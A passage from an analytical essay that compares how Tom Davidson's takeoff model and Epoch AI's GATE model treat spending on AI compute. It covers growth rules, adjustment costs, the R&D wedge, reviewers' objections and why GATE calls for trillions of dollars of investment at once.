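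After that, a developer can enlarge its run only as fast as the world's supply of chips grows. World spending on computation takes 17 years to reach a ceiling of 10% of GWP, or almost 23 years to reach one of 30%. Hardware research starts further below its ceiling and takes about 25 years to reach it. In most of Davidson's simulations, AI automates all cognitive work before spending on computation reaches 10% of GWP, so the height of that ceiling has little effect on his dates. The limit on the largest run's share matters much more, because the run reaches it within a few years of wake-up.

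A developer that concentrates many chips in its largest training run before wake-up has less room to concentrate more afterwards. Davidson points out that scaling up early could therefore prevent a sudden jump when AI becomes very capable. He adds that large early runs might cause wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by many years.

### How automation enlarges the budget

AI also affects spending through economic growth. Davidson uses a standard production function, which gives output from the amounts of capital and labour, and lets AI take over part of the labour:

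GWP ∝ K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute that runs AI workers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI does. AI therefore adds 0.5 × f × the growth rate of C to GWP growth. If C grows at 100% a year and AI does 20% of cognitive tasks, AI adds 10 percentage points to growth.

Davidson adds this extra growth directly to the growth of spending on computation, so in the example spending grows at 32% instead of 22%. The larger budget buys more computation to train AI that can do more tasks, which raises GWP again. By the time AI does about 45% of tasks, it adds as much to the growth of spending as the planned expansion does. He considers this approach conservative because an economy short of chips would probably direct more than a proportionate share of its AI workers to making them.

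These percentages come from a simplified version without bottlenecks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the full version, which has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In these functions, plentiful AI labour can only partly make up for a shortage of equipment or of labour on tasks that AI can't yet do. A given level of automation therefore has a smaller effect on GWP than in the simplified version.

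This feedback does not depend on profit. After wake-up, the share of GWP spent on computation grows at 19% a year (22% less the 3% growth of GWP) whether AI companies make or lose money. The rule also doesn't allow investors to reconsider. If AI automated the easy tasks and then stalled for lack of data, real investors might cut back, but spending in the model would keep growing.

### How much the spending assumptions matter

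Help from earlier AI shifts Davidson's dates more than faster spending does. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares scenarios with and without that help, which also differ in how much computation full automation requires and how favourable the other assumptions are.

| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100% automation, with AI's help | Without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Low requirement, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
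| Medium requirement, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| High requirement, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium requirement, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium requirement, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

In these runs, AI's help removes nine years from the medium best guess. The figures come from separate scenarios, so they differ from the median of 3.6 years that *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports across its random simulations. Those simulations also give a median date of 2045 for full automation.

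A simple calculation can isolate the spending assumptions. It starts at wake-up in the central scenario, where AI needs about 20 times as much effective compute to reach 20% of tasks, and 10,000 times as much as that to reach 100%. It assumes that FLOP per dollar grows at 25% and algorithmic efficiency at 31%, with no speedup from AI, and it ignores the delay from building up a stock of chips.

| Spending assumption | Years from wake-up to full automation | Years from 20% to 100% |
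|---|---|---|
| Davidson's rates | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| World spending grows at 10% | 15.0 | 12.9 |
| World spending grows at 40% | 10.3 | 8.6 |
| Largest run's share grows at 110% | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| Largest run's share can grow 100-fold | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| Largest run never costs more than $5 billion | 21.4 | 16.4 |

Varying chip production across the range Davidson considers plausible moves the date of full automation by less than five years. The speed at which the largest run's share grows doesn't change the date, because the share reaches its limit long before full automation whether it grows quickly or slowly. Faster growth slightly lengthens the interval from 20% to 100%, since more of the increase happens before AI reaches 20%. The limit on the share matters more, and room to grow by an extra factor of ten makes a difference of about three years.

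AI automation would shrink most of these differences by speeding up progress in hardware and algorithms. The exception is the last row, where spending stops soon after wake-up and full automation comes almost nine years later. Davidson's results are therefore fairly robust to how fast spending grows, as long as it keeps growing.

### Reviewers' objections

David Schneider-Joseph, a reviewer who follows machine-learning research closely, objects in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that Davidson's sensitivity analysis changes one parameter at a time and holds the others at their defaults. This can mislead if a parameter matters more when the others aren't at their defaults.

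For example, the speed at which the largest run's share grows hardly matters when the FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude. If the gap is one order of magnitude and the share can still grow the full tenfold, a developer could cross it in about a year and a half at Davidson's 75% growth rate, or in less than six months if the share could grow 100-fold in a year. Schneider-Joseph suggests averaging each parameter's effect over many settings of the others and testing parameters in pairs.

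He also asks for checks against reality, such as starting the model in 2012 and comparing its predictions with the next ten years of AI progress, or picking out early, surprising predictions, for around 2027, that could turn out to be wrong. Davidson lists validation among his open questions and refers to these suggestions. A run from 2012 would only partly test the spending rule, since it could check the growth rates before wake-up but not the response to wake-up.

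Schneider-Joseph doubts that spending will be decisive. He would not be shocked if a new prompting method or network design took AI "over the finish line" within a few years. He compares this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A steady growth rate for algorithmic efficiency can't represent such a sudden advance. If one occurred, AI could reach full automation before investors could expand chip production.

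Another reader questioned the link between research spending and progress, arguing that the growth models behind it have little empirical support. Davidson replied that his method matches existing trends when research budgets grow as they have recently, and predicts faster progress only when budgets or AI labour grow faster. Extending past trends would miss that acceleration. His simulations also use wide ranges for the returns to research, such as 0.8 to 5 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research. These ranges address the concern about false precision, but if research spending grows faster after wake-up, the model still extrapolates beyond the data he used to estimate the returns.

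### Companies that cannot raise the money

The same reader asked how automation would affect the incentive to invest. As AI takes over a task, the price of that task may fall, and displaced workers may have less to spend. Davidson answered that his model includes part of this. If AI supplied 100 times as much therapy, for example, therapy would become cheaper and its total value would grow by much less than 100 times. But the model has no unemployment, because workers move at once to tasks that AI can't do. He thought this omission mattered more for the wider economy than for AI research, where he expects automation to take over parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

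Falling prices reduce GWP growth in the model, but they never reduce a developer's willingness to build. Davidson conceded this objection, calling it a "significant weakness" that he had not modelled companies' incentives to invest in AI research and large training runs. He had assumed investment would grow faster once enough important actors recognised AI's potential, without deriving that growth from the profits they expected.

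He also described how the assumption could fail. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much larger than about $5 billion, even after many actors had woken up. On the path above, the largest run passes $5 billion within three months of wake-up and costs almost 15 times as much three years later.

A company can't always profit from a technology it recognises as valuable. Suppose AI does $3 trillion of work a year and its developers keep 5% of that value because they compete on price. They would earn $150 billion between them, before paying for staff and the computation used to serve customers. A $73 billion training run would take almost half of that revenue, and a rival could soon offer a similar model. Outside investors might still pay for the run if they expected much larger profits later. A government might pay for strategic reasons,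 which Davidson includes among the motives for wake-up.

Davidson's growth rates therefore assume that there is always a buyer for the next chip at the going price, so his rule is a better guide to how fast spending could grow than to how fast it would actually grow. When he made his concession, Epoch AI was already working on the model that became GATE, which derives investment from its future returns.

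## GATE: spending chosen to maximise welfare

GATE's spending rule adapts the Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model, which economists have long used to study how much a society should save. In Epoch AI's version, the social planner can invest in chips and AI research as well as in ordinary capital, such as factories and roads.

### The value of a future dollar

In *GATE*, the planner looks for the plan with the highest value of:

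**welfare = ∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt**

Here c(t) is consumption per person in year t, and the integral adds up welfare over all future years. The discount rate β, 5% by default, makes later years count for less. Population growth n, 0.25%, partly offsets this because more people share in later consumption. Relative risk aversion η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar adds 37% as much welfare if consumption doubles, and less than 4% as much if consumption rises tenfold.

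The formula implies an exchange rate between dollars in different years:

value today of a dollar consumed in year t = e^(−0.05t) × (c(t) / c(0))^(−1.45)

Population growth doesn't affect the return the planner requires, because a larger population counts for more in total welfare but each person gets a smaller share of the dollar. A dollar invested now must return $1.65 in ten years if consumption per person stays flat, $4.50 if it doubles, and about $46 if it rises tenfold. An AI boom therefore raises both the return on investment and the return the planner requires, since a very rich household gains little from another dollar.

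With η above 1, welfare also has an upper limit. A tenfold rise in consumption provides about 65% of the welfare gain from unlimited consumption. Once the planner expects AI to cause a very large boom, bringing the boom forward adds more welfare than making it larger.

Epoch AI took the discount rate and η from ordinary economics. Developed countries use discount rates of 3% to 7% to assess public projects. A review of 2,735 estimates of how readily households shift consumption between years gives an average η of about 1.7 for the United States. Epoch AI chose a lower value because richer households shift consumption more readily. These are reasonable defaults, but the estimates come from economies that grow a few percent a year, and GATE applies them to much faster growth.

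### What the planner can spend

Each year's choices must satisfy a resource constraint:

**L × c + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K ≤ Y**

Y is world output, which starts at $110 trillion, and L × c is total consumption. The other terms are spending on compute hardware (I_Q), hardware research (I_H), software research (I_S) and other physical capital (I_K). Every dollar invested reduces that year's consumption by a dollar. Investment can't be negative, so the planner can't turn unwanted chips back into consumption.

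The constraint has no ceiling like Cotra's 1% of GDP or Davidson's 10% of GWP. The planner can fund AI by cutting consumption or by not replacing other capital as it wears out. The world starts with $450 trillion of this other capital, and 6.5% wears out each year, so replacing the losses takes about $29 trillion a year. According to the announcement of *GATE*, the planner does move substantial resources from conventional capital into chip factories and data centres.

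In the best plan, the last dollar spent on each use adds the same welfare. If another dollar spent on chips added more welfare than another dollar spent on consumption, the planner would buy more chips until rising costs or falling benefits removed the difference.

### From a dollar to automated work

A dollar of hardware buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year at the start of 2025, before any extra cost of fast expansion. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 and grows 70% in the first year, while 30% of the hardware wears out. The effective compute from that dollar therefore rises by about a fifth in a year (1.7 × 0.7 = 1.19).

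The planner can instead put the dollar into research. For software, the equation is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I_S^λ

S is algorithmic efficiency, and θ is a constant that makes the equation match recent progress. With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate only from 70% to 77% a year. The exponent φ makes further progress harder as efficiency improves. GATE also slows growth as efficiency nears a maximum of 10,000 times the starting level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

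The published values of φ conflict. The paper gives 0.32 for software, but Epoch AI's documentation gives a ratio of λ to φ that implies 0.11. After a tenfold gain in software efficiency, a constant research budget would produce growth of about 25% a year with the first value and 41% with the second. This difference matters because the documentation lists the returns to research among the most important parameters.

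The planner then divides effective compute between training models and running them. Training adds to a single, continuous run, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By default, extra inference can make a model as capable as one with about 316 times as much training. The automation function uses this adjusted amount, M:

**f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀ M − log₁₀ R + Δ) / Δ**

f is the share of tasks that AI can do, f₀ is the share at the start (10%), R is the compute needed for full automation (10³⁶·⁵) and Δ is the FLOP gap in orders of magnitude. The formula applies only inside the gap. Below it the share stays at f₀, and above it the share is 1.

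Epoch AI sets the gap at 55% of the distance from the first training run to full automation, or about 5.9 orders of magnitude. AI therefore starts to automate new tasks when M reaches about 10³⁰·⁶. Each further tenfold increase in M adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, which reaches half at about 10³³·².

The starting value of M is about 10²⁸·², so the largest run has to grow roughly 230-fold before AI can do anything new, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁸ effective FLOP. GATE starts with 10²⁸ FLOP per year for running AI. Even without new chips or better software, the planner could cross the threshold in about 14 months by using all of it for training, though real companies would have to turn away their customers to do this.

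In GATE, running a model turns compute into digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one person. A worker on the easiest task needs 10¹⁵ effective FLOP per year, a figure that Epoch AI based loosely on an early network for recognising handwritten digits. A worker on the hardest task needs 10²⁴, about 30 times the estimate for the human brain that Epoch AI started from. At 2025 prices, a dollar of hardware supports a thousand workers on the easiest task, while one worker on the hardest needs $1 million of hardware. Each worker needs more compute if the model has had too little training for the task, and 100 times as much if the task calls for ten times as much training as the largest run has had.

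This gives the planner a reason to keep training after a task first becomes possible. A larger training run makes new tasks possible and reduces the compute needed to perform difficult ones, but it uses compute that could have run digital workers immediately.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, pointed out that this division leaves out experiments. He thinks AI companies use more compute for research than for either training or useful inference. In GATE, software research takes money but no chips, so the planner never has to choose between testing a new algorithm and training a larger model.

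Digital and human workers then produce output together with capital:

output ∝ (combined labour)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

In GATE, as in Davidson's full model, a shortage of labour on one task limits the value of plentiful labour on the others. GATE represents this with a substitution parameter of −0.65. The table uses that value to show output when digital workers are unlimited on every automated task and capital is constant, relative to an output of 1 in an economy without digital workers.

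| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks | Output if displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 |

The middle column shows GATE's default, in which people move freely to the tasks that AI can't do. In both columns most of the gain comes late, because each task that AI takes over removes part of the remaining bottleneck. A dollar spent early on training earns little from the first tasks it helps to automate, and most of its value comes from automating later tasks sooner.

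### Depreciation and adjustment costs

Compute hardware wears out much faster than other capital. At a failure rate of 30% a year, only about a third of chips still work after three years. Epoch AI took the rate from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. This is weak evidence for modern data centres, and replacement chips installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years.

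Rapid depreciation discourages the planner from buying chips long before they are useful. Depreciation matters less for training, because a trained model keeps its abilities after the chips that trained it have failed.

Adjustment costs slow the expansion itself. They stand for shortages of factories, specialised machines and materials when buyers want many more chips at once. The equation in the paper is:

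**I_Q = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((a × I_q × H / Q + 1)^χ − 1)**

I_Q is what the planner pays, and I_q is the price of the same hardware without adjustment costs. Q is the existing stock in FLOP per year, and H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys before adjustment costs. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply adjustment costs rise, and the timescale a, 2 years, sets how soon they start to matter.

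If x is the hardware added in a year as a share of the stock, dividing the planner's bill by the plain price gives:

cost multiple = ((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Adding hardware equal to 50% of the stock makes the numerator 2⁴ − 1 = 15 and the denominator 4, so the hardware costs 3.75 times its plain price. Adding 100% gives 80 / 8, or 10 times the plain price.

| Hardware added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple | Multiple for the last unit | Cost multiple if χ = 3 | Cost multiple if χ = 5 | Same expansion of other capital |
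|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 8 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 | 4.3 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 | 10 | 156 | 2.0 |

These costs make it cheaper to spread purchases over several years. Suppose the existing stock would cost $100 billion at the plain price. Adding another $100 billion of hardware in one year costs $1 trillion, while adding $50 billion in each of two years costs about $313 billion, ignoring depreciation. The second plan delivers half of the chips a year later, so the planner has to weigh the saving against the delay.

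The column for the last unit shows how the planner decides. The planner expands the stock by 50% if another dollar's worth of chips would add as much welfare as $8 of consumption, and by 100% if it would add as much as $27. The 100% expansion costs more than five times as much in total as the 50% expansion. Steep adjustment costs therefore limit the amount of hardware much more than they limit spending. When the planner values chips highly enough, much of the money goes on adjustment costs.

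Adjustment costs also apply to replacing worn-out chips. Keeping the stock constant means adding 30% a year, at 2.3 times the price without adjustment costs, although an industry that already makes those replacements would need no new factories. The equation also measures growth in FLOP rather than in chips, so if new chips become twice as fast, the same number of them counts as twice the expansion and has a higher cost multiple, even though the factories make no more chips. Both features probably make the equation overstate the cost of expansion.

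The timescale is better supported than the exponent. In a sample of 635 projects to build chip factories between 1990 and 2020, the average time from the start of construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. For the exponent, Epoch AI argues only that chips are harder to scale up than ordinary capital, where the standard exponent is 2. Its range is 3 to 5, over which the cost multiple for a 100% expansion varies from 4.3 to 24. The economist Ben Golub, another reviewer, called some of the model's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification of the formula for capital.

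Epoch AI also makes an error in explaining the timescale. It says that with quadratic costs and a timescale of one year, spending 100% of the stock's value in a year loses about 70% of the money. The equation gives a loss of about 27%, so Epoch AI seems to have swapped the shares lost and kept.

The starting values are also hard to reconcile. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the initial stock of 10²⁸ FLOP per year is worth only $10 billion, but Epoch AI sets initial compute investment at $200 billion a year. If the simulation uses these published numbers, the $200 billion expands the stock by 128%, and adjustment costs take 94% of the money. Epoch AI had reduced its estimate of the stock tenfold because not all existing hardware could be used for training. Without that reduction, adjustment costs would take about 74%.

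Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how money from AI automation pays for more chip factories, but he couldn't tell whether it allowed AI to change how quickly people can build them. In the equations, χ and a stay constant however capable AI becomes. If robots or AI engineers could halve construction times, expansion would become cheaper just when the planner would choose more of it.

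Adjustment costs also depend on the size of the existing stock, not on last year's budget. A company that multiplied its spending overnight would have to hire staff, find sites and sign contracts. GATE adds no separate cost for such a jump, so spending in its first year doesn't have to be close to the previous year's. According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment near the start of a simulation can differ greatly from today's because the planner chooses whatever maximises welfare.

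### Solving for the whole path

The equations are too complicated to solve with algebra, so Epoch AI searches for the best plan numerically. For each one-year step, the program sets how to divide output between consumption and the four kinds of investment, and how to divide compute between training and inference. Each set of shares must add up to 100%, which leaves five free choices a year.

The program plans for 160 years, so a complete plan consists of 800 numbers, but it reports only the first 80 years. It starts with a guess and calculates the resulting welfare. It then uses gradient descent, which developers also use to train neural networks, to find the small changes to the plan that would raise welfare most. It makes those changes and repeats the process until further changes barely raise welfare or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

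The longer horizon keeps the end of the calculation from distorting the results, because a planner who expected the world to end in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then. Epoch AI found that extending the horizon beyond 160 years made almost no difference.

Such a search can settle on a plan that is better than all similar plans but worse than a very different one. As a check, the program solves a simpler problem in which the planner makes one set of choices for each broad phase of automation. If the simpler plan gives higher welfare, the full search has failed. A second check uses a different welfare formula at very high consumption, where welfare gains become too small to guide the search. The documentation still warns that some parameter settings produce unreliable results.

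The planner optimises over all years at once, so its choice for 2025 takes account of what AI will be able to do in 2045. By default, the planner knows the automation function, the returns to research and the limits of hardware exactly. The model has no equivalent of wake-up because the planner knows AI's full potential from the start.

Suppose, for illustration, that a project costs $100 billion now, earns nothing for five years and adds $500 billion to consumption in the sixth. A rule based only on current earnings would reject it. If consumption per person grows at 3% a year, GATE's planner values the later sum at about $285 billion today and approves the project. If other investments already make consumption grow at 20% a year, the same sum is worth only $65 billion today, and the planner rejects the project.

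Foresight also changes how spending responds to assumptions about the distant future. If a forecaster lowers the estimate of the compute needed for full automation, Cotra's spending path stays the same. Davidson's changes only once AI reaches wake-up or starts to affect economic growth. In GATE, the planner can change investment in the first year, before AI has automated any new tasks.

### The R&D wedge

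The planner counts the whole benefit of a better algorithm, including the part that a company would lose to competitors and customers, so it invests more in research than companies would. Epoch AI's optional R&D wedge, ξ, corrects for this by making research look less productive to the planner than it is. The wedge defaults to 8 and ranges from 2 to 20.

With the wedge switched on, the planner makes the whole plan using the pessimistic returns. The program then calculates the results using research's true effect. Hardware and software improve faster than the planner expected, but it never revises the plan. Letting the planner learn and choose again each year would have taken much more computing time.

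The wedge's strength is unclear. The paper divides research spending by ξ inside the growth equation, but its formula for the benefit of an extra dollar leaves out a factor of 1/ξ. As printed, the formula makes research look about six times more rewarding at the default setting. With the missing factor restored, research looks 25% less rewarding, and the planner would spend about 29% less on it if nothing else changed. Elsewhere the paper describes a planner who underestimates returns by the full factor of ξ, which would cut research spending by about 91%. According to the documentation, the wedge lowers the true returns as well as the perceived ones.

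Whichever version the program uses, the wedge has little effect on the total. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) set it to 10 and found that AI investment in the first year barely changed. One likely reason is that the wedge applies only to research. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, whereas a company that buys chips to train a model may lose much of the benefit to competitors, as it can with research.

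The wedge can only reduce investment in research, although the real distortion could raise or lower it. Golub noted that companies in a winner-take-all market might overinvest in the short run to improve their chance of a monopoly. He also said that they ignore harms to others, such as political instability or loss of control of weapons, so slower development could be better for society even where companies capture too little of the benefit.

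### Doubt about how far automation can go

The other add-on removes the planner's certainty that AI will eventually do everything. The user lists several possible automation functions and gives each a probability. They follow the same path at first, but all except one level off before full automation. The planner then maximises expected welfare:

expected welfare = sum of (probability of each function × welfare if that function is true)

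Suppose the planner starts with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80%, and a 20% chance that it goes all the way. Nothing changes these beliefs while AI can do less than half of the tasks, since all three functions predict the same progress. Once AI passes the halfway point, the planner rules out the first possibility and divides each remaining probability by their total:

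- probability that automation stops at 80% of tasks: 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%
- probability of full automation: 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%

When AI passes 80%, the planner becomes certain of full automation. The documentation uses the same example but splits the lost 50 points equally, which gives 55% and 45%. The paper's method is correct, because passing the halfway point gives no reason to change the relative odds of the other two outcomes.

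The planner knows in advance that this evidence may arrive, and makes a separate plan for each set of functions that the evidence could leave possible. But M has to grow a lot before the evidence arrives. With the default settings, AI reaches half of all tasks only once M is about 100,000 times its starting value. A real investor would learn much sooner from sales, failed products and slowing progress.

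Uncertainty discourages investment partly because chips are worth less if automation stalls. Risk aversion adds to the effect because the household gains little from an extra dollar if automation succeeds and it is already rich, but if automation stalls, it has given up consumption when it was poorer.

Potlogea and Ho combined this add-on with the R&D wedge and assumed a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks. First-year investment fell by more than a third. It didn't fall further because even the bad outcome is a large gain by ordinary standards. In the earlier table, going from 10% to 30% automation raises output by about half, provided that workers can move to other tasks and digital workers are plentiful.

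The add-on also leaves out some important uncertainties. The functions differ only in where they level off, so the planner always knows how much compute the next task will take, if AI can do it at all. The planner also doesn't consider that customers may be slow to adopt AI, or that physical work may need expensive robots.

The program also always makes the most optimistic function the true one. If the user includes full automation as a possibility, it happens, and the probability the planner assigns to it can only rise. GATE can therefore simulate a world that invested too cautiously, but not one that spent trillions of dollars on chips and then found that automation had stalled.

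## Why GATE calls for trillions of dollars at once

According to Potlogea and Ho, the planner in GATE's default settings puts $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product, into AI in 2025, the first year of the simulation. That is about 125 times the model's starting value of $200 billion a year, which Epoch AI based on its estimate that the major AI companies spent about $50 billion a quarter on computing in 2024.

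### The published figures

Epoch AI has published several results for this spending, and they don't all measure the same thing. The announcement of *GATE* in March 2025 said that in the model, spending on AI development immediately takes 20% of world output, while investment in the supply of compute may exceed 10%, about 50 times the level at the time. Potlogea and Ho published higher figures in June. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* put the share at over a fifth, even when investors are unsure how much work AI can automate.

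| Result | Share of world output | Sum per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value for compute investment | 0.2% | $200 billion |
| Compute investment, March 2025 | more than 10% | more than $11 trillion |
| AI development, March 2025 | 20% | nearly $20 trillion |
| AI investment, June 2025 | 24% | $25 trillion |
| AI investment with the R&D wedge and doubt about automation, June 2025 | about 15% | about $16 trillion |

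The figure for compute is probably lower because it leaves out research. Rounding explains part of the gap between $20 trillion and $25 trillion, since 20% of GATE's starting output would be $22 trillion. Neither article explains why the share rose from 20% to 24%. Epoch AI may have changed a default setting, or the numerical search may have produced a different plan. Epoch AI's guide to the online version advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. The figure in the impact report is hard to reconcile with 15%, unless it describes a later year or a run without the R&D wedge.

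### The value of arriving sooner

GATE's planner spends trillions of dollars at once because full automation would be so valuable. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho argue that much of this would go to AI once it could do every job. So huge spending can make sense even before AI earns anything, if the spending makes full automation arrive sooner.

As a simplified example, suppose that full automation adds $50 trillion a year to consumption, and that consumption per person grows at 3% a year until then. With GATE's default preferences, the planner discounts future dollars at 5% + 1.45 × 3% = 9.35% a year. Reaching full automation one year sooner is then worth about $12 trillion today if it is 15 years away, and about $31 trillion if it is five years away.

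Now suppose that heavy spending brings the date forward from 20 years away to 10. The gain is ten extra years of $50 trillion, which are worth:

∫ from 10 to 20 of $50 trillion × e^(−0.0935t) dt ≈ $128 trillion

At $25 trillion a year, the planner could spend for about seven years before the cost exceeded the gain. If all the money came out of consumption, the limit would be closer to five years, because each further cut hurts more as people get poorer. Bringing automation forward from 20 years away to 18 is worth about $17 trillion, less than one year's spending. Spending this much is therefore worthwhile only if it speeds up automation a lot.

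In GATE, the benefits of AI spending follow within a couple of years, long before full automation. Potlogea and Ho found that economic growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and growth in the default simulation reaches 23% in 2027. In a $115 trillion economy, growth at that rate adds about $26 trillion of output in one year, roughly what the planner spent on AI in 2025.

Adjustment costs give the planner another reason to start early, because chips bought this year make next year's expansion cheaper. Adding $100 billion of chips costs $1 trillion if the existing stock is worth $100 billion, but $375 billion if it is worth $200 billion.

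### How little hardware the money buys

Adjustment costs also take nearly all of the money. The table applies GATE's cost equation to three first-year hardware budgets, using the published starting stock of $10 billion. The $25 trillion row is an upper limit because it leaves nothing for research. The last column uses Epoch AI's original estimate of the starting stock, $100 billion.

| Hardware budget | Chips bought, at the plain price | Cost of the last dollar's worth of chips | Chips bought with the larger starting stock |
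|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $13 billion | $45 | $51 billion |
| $10 trillion | $42 billion | $850 | $216 billion |
| $25 trillion | $54 billion | $1,680 | $284 billion |

A budget 125 times as large buys only about four times as much hardware, or between five and six times as much with the larger stock. The planner accepts these prices because each extra chip brings automation closer, and GATE includes no cheaper way to speed it up.

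The $25 trillion is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the world should have. It depends heavily on the exponent in the cost equation, for which Epoch AI has little evidence. A real company facing such prices would probably wait for new factories to open. The planner can wait too, but it loses trillions of dollars in future consumption for each year it waits.

### Turning on the add-ons

GATE's optional components slowed economic growth less than Potlogea and Ho expected, and most of the AI spending remained. The R&D wedge alone barely changed first-year investment. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks lowered that investment from 24% of gross world product to about 15%, which is still around 80 times the starting value.

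In GATE, a 50% chance of failure cuts hardware spending by 37%. Under the model's cost equation, that corresponds to a loss of only about 30% of an extra chip's value. Halving the value would cut spending by about 60%, if nothing else changed. Chips bought in 2025 keep most of their value because they help AI reach the first 30% of tasks, which it does whether or not the failure occurs.

The third add-on stops displaced workers from moving to other tasks. Potlogea and Ho report growth rather than first-year investment for the simulation with all three add-ons. Growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still passes 30% around full automation.

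The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried the online version of GATE for their podcast. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), Benzell describes setting the compute needed for full automation to the highest value allowed, 10⁴¹ FLOP, more than 30,000 times the default. World growth in the model still reached 10% a year by 2030. Benzell objected that the model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

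These experiments show that the result doesn't depend on one optimistic setting. They are weaker evidence that the result is right, because every run keeps most of the model's structure. None of the runs includes slow adoption of AI by companies, a need for robots to do physical work, or chip buyers who get only part of the benefit their chips produce.

### What the calibration matches

At the start of GATE's simulation, AI can already do 10% of tasks. According to a footnote in *GATE*, Epoch AI chose this share to make the model's spending on compute match actual spending as a share of GDP. It therefore seems odd that the planner departs from that level of spending in the first year.

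Epoch AI's documentation is more specific and refers to spending on runtime compute, the computation that runs existing AI. This removes the contradiction between low current spending and large investment, because the calibration concerns what the economy pays to use AI with its present abilities, while the planner's investment depends on what AI will be able to do later.

The 10% figure, which Benzell complained came from nowhere, is consistent with such low spending because digital workers in GATE are so plentiful on the easiest tasks that an extra one is worth very little. AI can therefore do a tenth of all tasks while the economy pays only a tiny share of its output for the computation.

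The evidence for the figure is still weak. An appendix to the paper bases it on the share of world output spent on compute by the 2000s, which it puts at 0.1%, rather than on present spending. A footnote gives the chip industry's revenue in 2005 as about 0.4% of world output. The appendix also cites research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation and related changes altered the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017, but their research covers all kinds of automation, including industrial machinery.

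The larger problem is that Epoch AI didn't fit GATE to how people currently invest for the future. It could have looked for beliefs, preferences or adjustment costs that would make the planner choose $200 billion in 2025, and then run the simulation from there. The paper suggests that other researchers calibrate the model to current compute spending, and the *Impact report 2025* still lists calibration with real-world data as further work. Without that calibration, we can't tell from the gap between $200 billion and $25 trillion whether investors or the model's assumptions are wrong.

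### Underinvestment or a faulty model

Epoch AI's articles differ in how seriously they take the result. The March announcement lists the 20% share among the model's "unrealistic predictions", which it attributes to simplifications such as leaving out robots. In June, Potlogea and Ho argued that if the result is even close to right, AI investment is too conservative and talk of a bubble is mistaken. They thought the simulations should make people at least somewhat more inclined to believe that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm that AI development might cause.

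Potlogea and Ho were unsure why real investment was so much lower than GATE's figure. Individual companies may capture only a small part of AI's benefits, or may expect regulation and heavy taxes on unusually high profits. Investors may dislike risks that they can't quantify, assume that the future will resemble the past, or copy one another. They also accepted that GATE might be wrong in ways that investors can see.

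Golub notes in his review that, by a standard result in economics, a planner and a competitive market choose the same investment if markets are sufficiently complete and nobody's research benefits others for free. So if GATE described the technology correctly and markets met those conditions, investors would already be spending trillions. They aren't, so either they can't collect enough of the return or they don't expect the boom.

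Interest rates are one way to tell these explanations apart. If consumption per person grew at 23% a year, households with GATE's default preferences would need a return of about 38% a year to be willing to save. People who expected such a boom would try to borrow against their future wealth, which would push interest rates up even if AI companies could capture none of the gains. Benzell mentions research that infers from low interest rates that advanced AI isn't close. Low rates suggest that most savers don't expect the boom, though they don't prove that it won't happen. GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, which *GATE* lists as a limitation because market prices would allow an early test of the model.

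GATE's growth figures also count against its investment result. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put its probability at about one in a thousand. GATE's growth depends on the planner's spending, so low growth in a world that spent far less would not refute the model. But Benzell and Fradkin doubt that the economy could reorganise so quickly at all. If $25 trillion of spending in 2025 could not have produced that growth, the main reason for spending it no longer holds.

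### Robots, adoption and market power

GATE assumes that AI can eventually replace workers at every task without extra equipment, so AI can lay bricks as soon as enough compute is available. The model doesn't distinguish physical from cognitive work because good measurements of the value of physical tasks and the cost of robots were lacking. This omission inflates the planner's reward by more than the share of physical work suggests, because most of the gain in output comes from automating the last tasks. If physical jobs held automation at half of all tasks for a decade, most of the gains that justify early spending would arrive ten years late.

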